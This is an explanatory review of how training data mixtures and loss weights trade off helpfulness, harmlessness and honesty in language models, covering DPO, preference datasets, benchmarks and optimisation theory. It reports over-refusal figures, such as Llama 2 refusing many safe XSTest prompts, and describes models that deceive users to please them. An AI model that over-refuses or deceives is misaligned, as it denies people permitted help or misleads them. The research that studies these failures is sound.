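# Choosing training data mixtures to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty in language models

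## Training mixtures and the three goals

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a court judgment, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, using far fewer, more carefully chosen examples. Some of these show the model how to carry out a task, while others show it how to decline a dangerous request or say that it does not know.

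The *data mixture* is the set of datasets used in one stage of this training, along with each dataset's share of the examples, called its *mixture weight*. The weights sum to one, so a stage with 16,000 task examples and 4,000 safety examples has weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weights matter because training on any of the datasets changes the same parameters, so training that makes a model more likely to refuse a request for a bomb recipe can also make it more likely to refuse a question about fireworks.

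### Where a mixture enters training

The earliest place to choose a mixture is *instruction tuning*, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Developers train the model on prompts with good answers, and each training step makes those answers a little more probable. A task example might be a request for a summary followed by the summary, and a safety example is a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. Choosing the mixture means choosing how many examples of each kind to include.

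Later stages use *preference data*: a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks the better one. Developers can train a separate *preference model* (or reward model) on such pairs, so that it gives any answer a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual loss for this step as

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

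Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The mixture affects the loss through $\mathcal{D}$, the pool of pairs. With nine helpfulness pairs for every harmlessness pair, the scores will mostly reflect what labellers found helpful.

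Reinforcement learning then uses the preference model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and training moves the language model towards higher scores while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The set of prompts is a second mixture, which is easy to overlook because it has no labels. If it contains no harmful requests, even a preference model that scores refusals perfectly can do little to improve how the language model responds to them.

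*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the separate preference model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model can itself play the part of the preference model. Its score for an answer, $s_\theta$, and the loss built on that score are:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

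- $x$, $y_w$, $y_l$ and $\sigma$ mean what they meant above. $\mathcal{D}$ is again the pool of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the same model as it stood after instruction tuning.
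- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference.

This is the earlier loss with $s_\theta$ in place of the preference model's score $r_\phi$. An answer scores well if the model in training gives it a higher probability than the frozen reference does. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.139, $\sigma$ returns 0.535, and the pair's loss drops to 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have more influence on the update than pairs it already orders correctly.

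An *objective weight* is a number that multiplies one goal's loss or reward. It differs from a mixture weight, although papers often write both as $w$. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, in which developers train one reward model per goal and then maximise a weighted sum of the scores. A developer could give harmlessness half the weight in that sum even if only a tenth of the prompts are harmful.

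### Three goals, and three kinds of honesty

The names of the three goals come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that calls a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A *helpful* assistant attempts the task clearly and concisely, asks for missing details, and redirects requests based on a poor plan. A *harmless* one avoids offensive and discriminatory content, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. An *honest* one gives accurate information, does not misstate its own abilities, and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

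Askell and colleagues expected these goals to conflict, most clearly when a user wants help with something harmful, and thought the best behaviour would be a compromise. They also held that what counts as harmful varies with people, culture and context, and if so, no single mixture can suit every product.

Honesty needs to be divided further, because researchers use the word for at least three things: stating truths, admitting ignorance, and not deceiving. A model can do one of these and fail at another. A model that repeats a popular myth it has learned says something false without intending to deceive. A model that guesses a date correctly states a truth but conceals that it was guessing. A model that has the right answer but drops it to please a mistaken user is deceiving, however much else it knows. *BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests separately for admitting ignorance,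 deception, and consistency. The nine models it examined generally answered what they knew but rarely declined to answer when unsure.

Abstention training, which teaches a model to say "I don't know", directly targets the second kind of honesty and may do nothing for the third. Ordinary helpfulness labels can even work against honesty. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested their preference models on comparisons with known right answers and found three confident errors. In all three, the better answer admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, fluent and misleading. The researchers had told the crowdworkers who labelled the training data that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that did not work.

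### What the public datasets contain

Four public preference datasets appear repeatedly in research on mixtures. Bai and colleagues gathered HH-RLHF at Anthropic. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset from Peking University that focuses heavily on safety. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human labellers to build *UltraFeedback*. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA built *HelpSteer* by asking human labellers what makes an answer helpful.

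| Dataset | Source | What the labels record | Labellers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Bai and colleagues | The more helpful, or the more harmful, of two answers in a conversation | Crowdworkers | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ji and colleagues | Preferences for helpfulness and for harmlessness; a harm category and severity for unsafe answers | Humans together with AI | 166,800 preference pairs; 265,000 answers with safety labels |
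| UltraFeedback | Cui and colleagues | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, each from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts |
| HelpSteer | Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4 | About 200 people in the US | 37,120 answers to 10,459 prompts |

Each pair in HH-RLHF addresses only one goal, either helpfulness or harmlessness. For the harmlessness pairs, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* answer, so anyone who trains on these pairs has to reverse the label. The first batch has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, the second has 52,000 and 2,000, and the third has 22,000 and none. Developers who train on only the first batch therefore use about 49% harmlessness data, and those who pool all three use about 27%, perhaps without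 having chosen the proportion. The labels are also noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

For the "dual-preference" data in PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues had each pair of answers labelled once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so an experimenter can keep the prompts fixed and change only the weight given to each goal. Each remaining pair has a single overall judgement that already reflects a trade-off between the two goals.

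Neither UltraFeedback nor HelpSteer has a label for harm. UltraFeedback is unusual in scoring two of the three kinds of honesty separately. Its "truthfulness" score measures agreement with the instructions and with real-world knowledge, and its "honesty" score measures whether a model knows what it does not know and says so. HelpSteer's nearest equivalent is correctness, which correlates strongly with its helpfulness ratings (0.85). *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes HelpSteer's successor, HelpSteer2, as having 10,679 prompts with two answers each and the same five attributes. For a later successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 human-labelled pairs, with added science, code and multilingual material. They filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so the dataset adds helpfulness data to a mixture but almost nothing about when to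 refuse.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often the goals favoured different answers. Helpfulness and correctness did so in 2.7% of the HelpSteer pairs with both labels, and helpfulness and honesty did so in 18.1% of UltraFeedback pairs. The two figures are hard to compare because humans scored HelpSteer and GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback. Tsoi and Dönmez note that GPT-4's scores follow answer length more closely than human scores do, and Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers. Still, most pairs in both datasets involve no conflict between these goals, and any trade-off comes from the minority that do.

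### What the tests measure

Researchers often measure helpfulness with AlpacaEval. A model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The score is the *win rate*, the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. This score is biased toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper's corrected version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length, which narrows the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

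IFEval needs no judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, created roughly 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using a given keyword three times. IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 are both called tests of helpfulness, but their scores can move in opposite directions. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares ways of picking answer pairs for DPO, one method raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 28.9 percentage points while the IFEval score fell by 1.6.

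Developers test models for harm in several ways. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a collection of more than 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, balanced between toxic and benign. It was designed for hate-speech detectors, but developers of chat models also use the statements as prompts and count how many continuations a classifier flags. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of harm, with 21,000 test questions in 66 categories, from hate speech to fraud. A judge model trained for the benchmark decides whether each answer is safe, and the share of safe answers is the model's safety rate.

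A model can get a perfect safety rate by refusing everything. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for safety alone. Its share of harmless answers rose from 69.2% to 99.5%, but its helpfulness score fell from 2.33 to −7.21. Training for helpfulness alone raised the score to 9.52 but cut the share of harmless answers to 38.9%, so the safety-only model would rank best of the three on a harm test alone.

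The remedy is to measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside harm. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model from the same year refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with more of the unsafe prompts than any other model tested, so neither a low refusal count nor a high safety rate is a good guide on its own.

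XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B handled nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. Their replacement has 80,000 safe prompts, which a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones. It also has a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. This correlation is strong, but comparing finished models does not show how much of it comes from their training data. Newer models tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors.

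The usual test of honesty is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and finance. Wang and colleagues use a multiple-choice version, where the score is the share of probability that the model puts on the true answers among four or five options, so it rewards stating truths but not admitting ignorance. Cui and colleagues took prompts for UltraFeedback from TruthfulQA, so when a training mixture includes UltraFeedback, a gain on the test may partly reflect familiarity with the questions unless someone has removed them. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize invented information in pieces of text, but a model that can do this may still invent information in its own answers. Neither test provides much evidence about deception.

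### Share and count

In experiments on mixtures, researchers report the amount of each type of data as either a share of the total or a number of examples, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, an experimenter with 20,000 task examples can include 1,000 safety examples by adding them to the set or by replacing 1,000 task examples, which keeps the total fixed.

| | Task examples | Safety examples | Total | Safety share |
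|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 4.8% |
| Swapping | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5.0% |

At this dose the two designs hardly differ. With 10,000 safety examples, adding gives a safety share of 33%, while swapping gives 50% and halves the number of task examples. If the model becomes less helpful after the swap, the cause could be the added safety examples or the missing task examples, and the experiment can't separate the two. The missing task examples are a plausible cause. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares models trained on a full instruction dataset with models trained on smaller, carefully selected parts of it, and those trained on the full dataset had a consistent advantage on IFEval. Adding avoids this confusion but makes the training run longer.

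A share also doesn't show the number of examples. Five per cent of 20,000 examples is 1,000, but five per cent of 2,000 is only 100, which may be too few to cover the kinds of request that a model should refuse. If the training program draws examples at random according to the mixture weights, it will repeat examples from a small dataset with a large weight. For instance, if the 1,000 safety examples get a weight of 0.2 in a run of 20,000 draws, the model trains on each of them about four times. Their share is then four times what it was in the swap, but the dataset contains no new examples of harmful requests.

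## What a mixture weight does: the theory

A training program that draws examples according to the mixture weights is minimising a weighted average of the datasets' losses. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, write this out for models that learn several translation tasks, and the same algebra covers helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty data:

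$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(x\in\text{dataset }i)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\mid x\in\text{dataset }i\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the loss on example $x$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the average loss on dataset $i$, and $w_i$ is that dataset's mixture weight.

The weights determine how much a rise in one loss counts against a fall in another. Suppose a change to the parameters would lower the safety loss by 0.3 and raise the task loss by 0.1. With weights of 0.8 for task data and 0.2 for safety data, the change raises the mixed loss by 0.02, so training moves away from it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the change lowers the mixed loss by 0.02, so training moves towards it.

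The formula assumes that every example counts equally. Many fine-tuning programs instead average the loss over tokens (words or fragments of words), so a dataset with long answers has more influence than its share of the examples.

### Drawing more often, or multiplying the loss

A developer who wants safety data to count for more can draw it more often or multiply its loss by an objective weight. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the two. If dataset $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of the examples and should count as a share $a_i$, multiplying its loss by $a_i/f_i$ gives $\sum_i f_i(a_i/f_i)\mathcal{L}_i=\sum_i a_i\mathcal{L}_i$. Drawing it with probability $a_i$ gives the same sum, so the average training step is also the same.

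Individual steps are not. Training estimates the gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest, from a few random examples at a time, and the estimate is noisy. For a single parameter, with $g_i$ as the gradient on dataset $i$, the average squared gradient is

$$\text{resampling: }\sum_i a_i\,g_i^2\qquad\qquad\text{reweighting: }\sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{f_i}\,g_i^2$$

If a dataset has a tenth of the examples but should have a weight of 0.6, its coefficient is 0.6 under resampling and 3.6 under reweighting. The coefficient is larger under reweighting because the program rarely samples the dataset's examples and takes a very large step each time it does.

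An and colleagues demonstrate this effect on a problem with one parameter and two minima, the better at 1 and the worse at −1. With the proportions just given and a learning rate of 0.5, a reweighted run that started at 1.1 ended at −1 after a few steps. A resampled run started further away, at 2.0, but stayed near 1. Language models train on batches of many examples, which reduces the noise under both methods. They may therefore never make such a dramatic jump, though the sixfold gap in the coefficient remains.

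One drawback of resampling is that it repeats examples when increasing a small dataset's weight, whereas reweighting uses each example once and takes a larger step. But reweighting wastes computation when reducing a large dataset's weight. If half the examples are harmlessness pairs but the developer wants them to count for a tenth, the program still uses half its computing time on them before scaling their contribution down to a tenth. Resampling avoids this by drawing fewer of them, though the model may never train on some.

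Long training can also remove the effect of a loss weight. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with loss weights between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they bore no clear relation to how often a network answered "dog". On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, about the same as the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. Removing some of the cat or dog pictures from the training data did change the predictions, and loss weights did not undo the change.

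This is probably because a network that classifies every training example correctly no longer has to trade accuracy on one example for accuracy on another. In the simple linear case, the final boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. The effect of repeating an example therefore fades, as does the effect of multiplying its loss, but a new example can still move the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account.

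Mixture weights still matter in ordinary fine-tuning, including alignment training, partly because the training is usually short. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. A penalty on large parameters also preserved part of the weights' effect.

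### Which trade-offs the weights can reach

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of models that no other model dominates. Any model that minimises the weighted loss, with all weights above zero, is on the front, since a model that dominated it would have a lower weighted loss. The converse is often false, because the front can include models that do not minimise the weighted loss for any choice of weights. Developers who sweep the weights, training one model at each of several settings, rely on the converse.

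Suppose that only three models are possible, with these losses on helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Model | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful specialist | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless specialist | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No model dominates the balanced one, but a sweep over the weights will never select it. Its weighted loss is 0.6 for any choice of weights, while at least one specialist always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. If both of the balanced model's losses were 0.4 instead, it would have the lowest weighted loss whenever the helpfulness weight was between 0.4 and 0.6.

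Xin and colleagues state that no such gaps occur if every loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Some set of weights then reaches each point on the front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that weighted sums miss the concave parts of a front, and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Geometrically, a set of weights is a straight line that slides towards the front until it touches, so it cannot reach the bottom of a dent in the front.

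Neural networks do not have convex losses. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove that even a simple linear network, with one hidden layer shared by several tasks, can have points on its front that no weighted sum can reach. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach the lowest possible loss on every task at once, so the front is a single point and any task weights reach it. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and weighted sums generally miss some of the front, particularly points with balanced performance.

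They checked this by training models to predict the torque of three robot arms. They tried 100,000 random sets of weights, and most of the resulting models did well on one or two arms and badly on the rest. Two algorithms that combine the tasks' gradients in a different way found balanced solutions in the region that the random weights had missed. However, the network had only one hidden unit, and the proofs cover only the narrowest possible layer and a layer one unit too narrow to avoid the problem. The proofs establish that the problem exists but give little indication of how often it would occur in a language model.

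Theory also gives a reason for optimism. Language models normally choose their answers at random, and this randomness fills in dents in the trade-off curve. Hu and colleagues point out that using one model for half the answers and another for the rest gives the average of their losses, which lies on the straight line between them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. If a policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) may choose at random, the achievable rewards form a convex set, and sweeping positive weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy. The proof allows any policy, including those that a network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent.

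Even then, the balance between goals can be hard to control through the weights. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions, one earning rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 on the two goals and the other earning 0.8 and 0.2. At equal weights, every random mix of the actions scores the same, but at 0.51 to 0.49 the best policy always takes the same action. A developer who wanted an even mix could not get it reliably by adjusting the weights. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this jump by making the best policy shift gradually as the weighted reward changes.

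Fixed weights do better in experiments than the theory suggests. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, with French making up between 10% and 90% of the examples. They compared the results with five algorithms that adjust each task's influence during training, and every algorithm's results fell on the same trade-off curve as the fixed shares. Most of these algorithms compute a separate gradient for each task, which slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. A model four times as deep, trained with fixed shares, ran at a similar speed and improved the whole trade-off curve. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that a plain sum of the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat the complex methods.

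Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had only 610,000 examples to French's 41 million. The training losses for the two languages still traded off against each other, but the losses on held-out text did not, and a split of about 0.3 to 0.7 was best for both languages there. Overfitting the smaller dataset can therefore explain part of an apparent conflict between two datasets.

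There is less evidence from alignment itself. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that a sweep of linear weights on alignment data for a language model explored the front irregularly, and attributes this to the non-convex loss. That explanation is plausible, but the irregular results do not establish it. No theory yet explains why fixed weights do so well on neural networks. Hu and colleagues point out that the theorem Xin and colleagues cite requires convex losses, so it cannot explain the latter's experiments, and they call for a new theory. A sweep is still a reasonable way to look for a mixture, but equal steps in the weights may not produce equal steps in behaviour.

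A separate difficulty is that a training step against the weighted gradient can worsen one goal even when another step would improve both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, where they give each goal its own DPO loss. Suppose the gradients for two goals are $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is $(0.68,0.16)$, and a small step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second. A small step against $(0.5,1)$ would lower both. Their method corrects the weighted gradient towards such directions and limits the correction to keep the update consistent with the developer's weights. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Other methods, such as AutoMixAlign, change the weights during training.

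### When the weights should not matter

Suppose that no prompt appears in more than one dataset, that the model can tell the datasets' prompts apart, and that it has enough capacity to learn a separate response to each prompt. The mixed loss then splits into one term per prompt. A positive weight scales a term without moving its minimum, so every set of positive weights leads to the same model, which answers the task prompts well and refuses the harmful ones. Hu and colleagues' wide network, which has a single best point, is an example.

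A real trade-off therefore needs a cause. The datasets may disagree about the same prompt, the model may be too small, or training may stop before the model has fitted everything, as in Byrd and Lipton's early epochs. Regularisation may also penalise fitting both datasets. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) builds this last cause into its definition of contradictory preferences. Two preferences contradict each other if the regularisation penalty makes a model that satisfies both less likely than a model that satisfies only one, even though satisfying both would be better without the penalty.

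Limited capacity can produce thresholds as well as gradual losses. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) examines models trained on web text mixed with a small dataset dense in facts. It compares a model of limited size to someone filling a knapsack with whatever is worth most for the space. Below a critical share of the mixture, or below a critical model size, the small dataset is not worth the space, and the model may gain nothing from it. The critical share follows a power law in model size. Using a random subset of the factual dataset helped, as did rewriting the facts more compactly. Factual recall differs from learning when to refuse, so these thresholds can't be assumed to apply to safety data, but they show that a small weight need not have a proportionally small effect.

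This may also explain over-refusal. A question about fireworks and a request for a bomb recipe have different right answers, so a model that distinguished them perfectly could answer the first and refuse the second without any trade-off. A model that represents them in nearly the same way has to treat them alike, and the mixture weights then determine whether it answers or refuses. If that is the cause, better examples near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests should help more than a better ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data.

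### When two goals disagree about one prompt

Sometimes the conflict is real. Suppose a prompt appears equally often in a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset, with the same two answers, A and B. Helpfulness labellers prefer A with probability 0.9, and harmlessness labellers with probability 0.1. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the pooled data favours A with probability

$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.1=0.66$$

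A preference model fitted to the pool will score A higher, even though neither group of labellers prefers A 66% of the time. At equal weights the probability is 0.5 and the answers tie. Any further shift towards harmlessness makes B score higher, so a small change in the mixture can reverse the behaviour on this prompt without changing it on prompts where the two groups agree.

The relevant weight is each dataset's share of the examples with this kind of prompt, which can differ greatly from its share of the whole mixture. Suppose the mixture is 10% harmlessness data and 90% helpfulness data, and prompts of this kind make up 20% of the harmlessness data and 1% of the helpfulness data. Then 2% of all examples are prompts of this kind from the harmlessness data, and 0.9% are prompts of this kind from the helpfulness data. Harmlessness therefore has a weight of about 0.69 on these prompts, and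 the pooled probability for A falls to 0.35.

Pooling pairs also differs from adding up the scores of two separate reward models. Suppose the helpfulness labellers choose A 90% of the time and the harmlessness labellers choose it only 2% of the time. In the pooled data, B overtakes A once the helpfulness weight drops below about 0.55. With separate models, the helpfulness model scores A higher by $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$ and the harmlessness model scores B higher by $\log(0.98/0.02)\approx3.89$, so B overtakes A once the helpfulness weight drops below about 0.64. A developer who sets the helpfulness weight to 0.6 therefore gets A if it is a mixture weight and B if it is an objective weight.

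### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a single preference model does with conflicting labels when there are more than two answers, which is harder to see than with two. The paper uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the preference model, such as the labeller's identity or, in pooled HH-RLHF data, the goal the labeller was judging.

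Their result concerns the *Borda count*, an old voting rule. For an answer $a$ in a set of possible answers $\mathcal{A}$, they define it as

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a label drawn from the pool prefers $a$ to $b$. The Borda count is thus an answer's average success against the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a preference model trained with the usual logistic loss ranks the answers in exactly this order.

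Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted success equals its average actual success. Predicted success rises with the answer's score, so the answer with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score. They trace the equality between predicted and actual success back through several rediscoveries to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

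*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue wins six and green wins two, so red comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, blue would win. If the two groups were datasets for different goals, weighted 0.4 and 0.6, the best answer for the more heavily weighted goal would lose. The outcome therefore depends on which answers the developers compare, as well as on the weights.

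The Borda count also barely reflects how much each user stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The model learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms the few who need it. Averaging the benefit across users would instead favour mentioning it. They also prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone. The Borda and average-benefit rankings agree when the hidden context acts like random noise that affects all answers alike, but a clash between helpfulness and harmlessness is concentrated on particular answers.

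The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely chosen score for every answer. A real preference model computes all its scores from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe how this can break even the weakest guarantee. A model with linear scores can rank one answer above another that every labeller prefers, because fitting the remaining comparisons matters more to the total loss. The proof doesn't establish that such cases are common. Larger models have more freedom to fit each comparison, which may be one reason Bai and colleagues found larger preference models more robust to a mixture of goals.

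### Scoring answers with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. When a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

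where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the fraction inside it determines the predicted probability that $a$ wins. If labels about an answer keep conflicting, the model can fit them by raising $\sigma$. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. In both, the spread reflects disagreement in the labels and does not have to vanish as the data grows.

A developer can use the spread to choose cautiously, ranking answers by the score that each has only a 1% chance of falling below, rather than by mean score. This cautious score is about −3.7 for an answer with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and about −0.7 for one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The developer would therefore choose the second answer despite its lower mean.

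They tested this on HH-RLHF, with half the comparisons labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured how often each preference model scored an unsafe answer above a safe one, on prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, and how often it agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Preference model | Training data | Prefers the unsafe answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
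|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both goals scores between the two specialists on each measure. Without the cautious rule, the distributional models do slightly worse on safety than the standard model, so the gain comes from how a developer uses the spread. The better of the two cautious models roughly halves the unsafe preferences but loses two percentage points of agreement on helpfulness. These figures describe only preference models, and a language model trained against one of them might behave differently.

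Developers can also use the same models to detect that a dataset mixes goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that differences between answers explain, and attribute the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-spread version, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness data and 0.77 on harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two together. A developer who has pooled HH-RLHF already knows which goal each pair came from, and could train two preference models and combine their scores explicitly. The distributional method is more useful where nobody recorded the goal, for instance when labellers interpreted the same instructions differently.

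Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that a separate distribution of scores for each answer no longer shows which scores belong together. If two answers each please half the labellers, their distributions look identical whether or not it is the same half both times. They accept that this does little harm when a model is judged on single answers, but over a series of decisions it could hide that one group loses every time. They propose learning a set of reward functions instead, each satisfying a different group of compatible preferences.

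## Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness preferences

Research on how much harmlessness data to mix with helpfulness data goes back to a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on eleven mixtures of their two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons because they had only that many for harmlessness. They measured how often each model scored the better answer higher, separately for held-out helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

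Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other kind. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so these models had learned a rule that often favored the wrong answer on the other data. People judging helpfulness prefer the answer that does more of what the user asked, but when the user asks for help robbing a bank, that answer is usually the worse one. Similarly, a model that has learned to reward refusals will give a low score to a full answer to a cooking question.

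Mixtures of the two avoided this, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models. Their average accuracy over the two goals rose steeply as the mixture moved away from either extreme and was fairly flat in between. The smaller models' average accuracy rose more gradually to a distinct peak in the middle.

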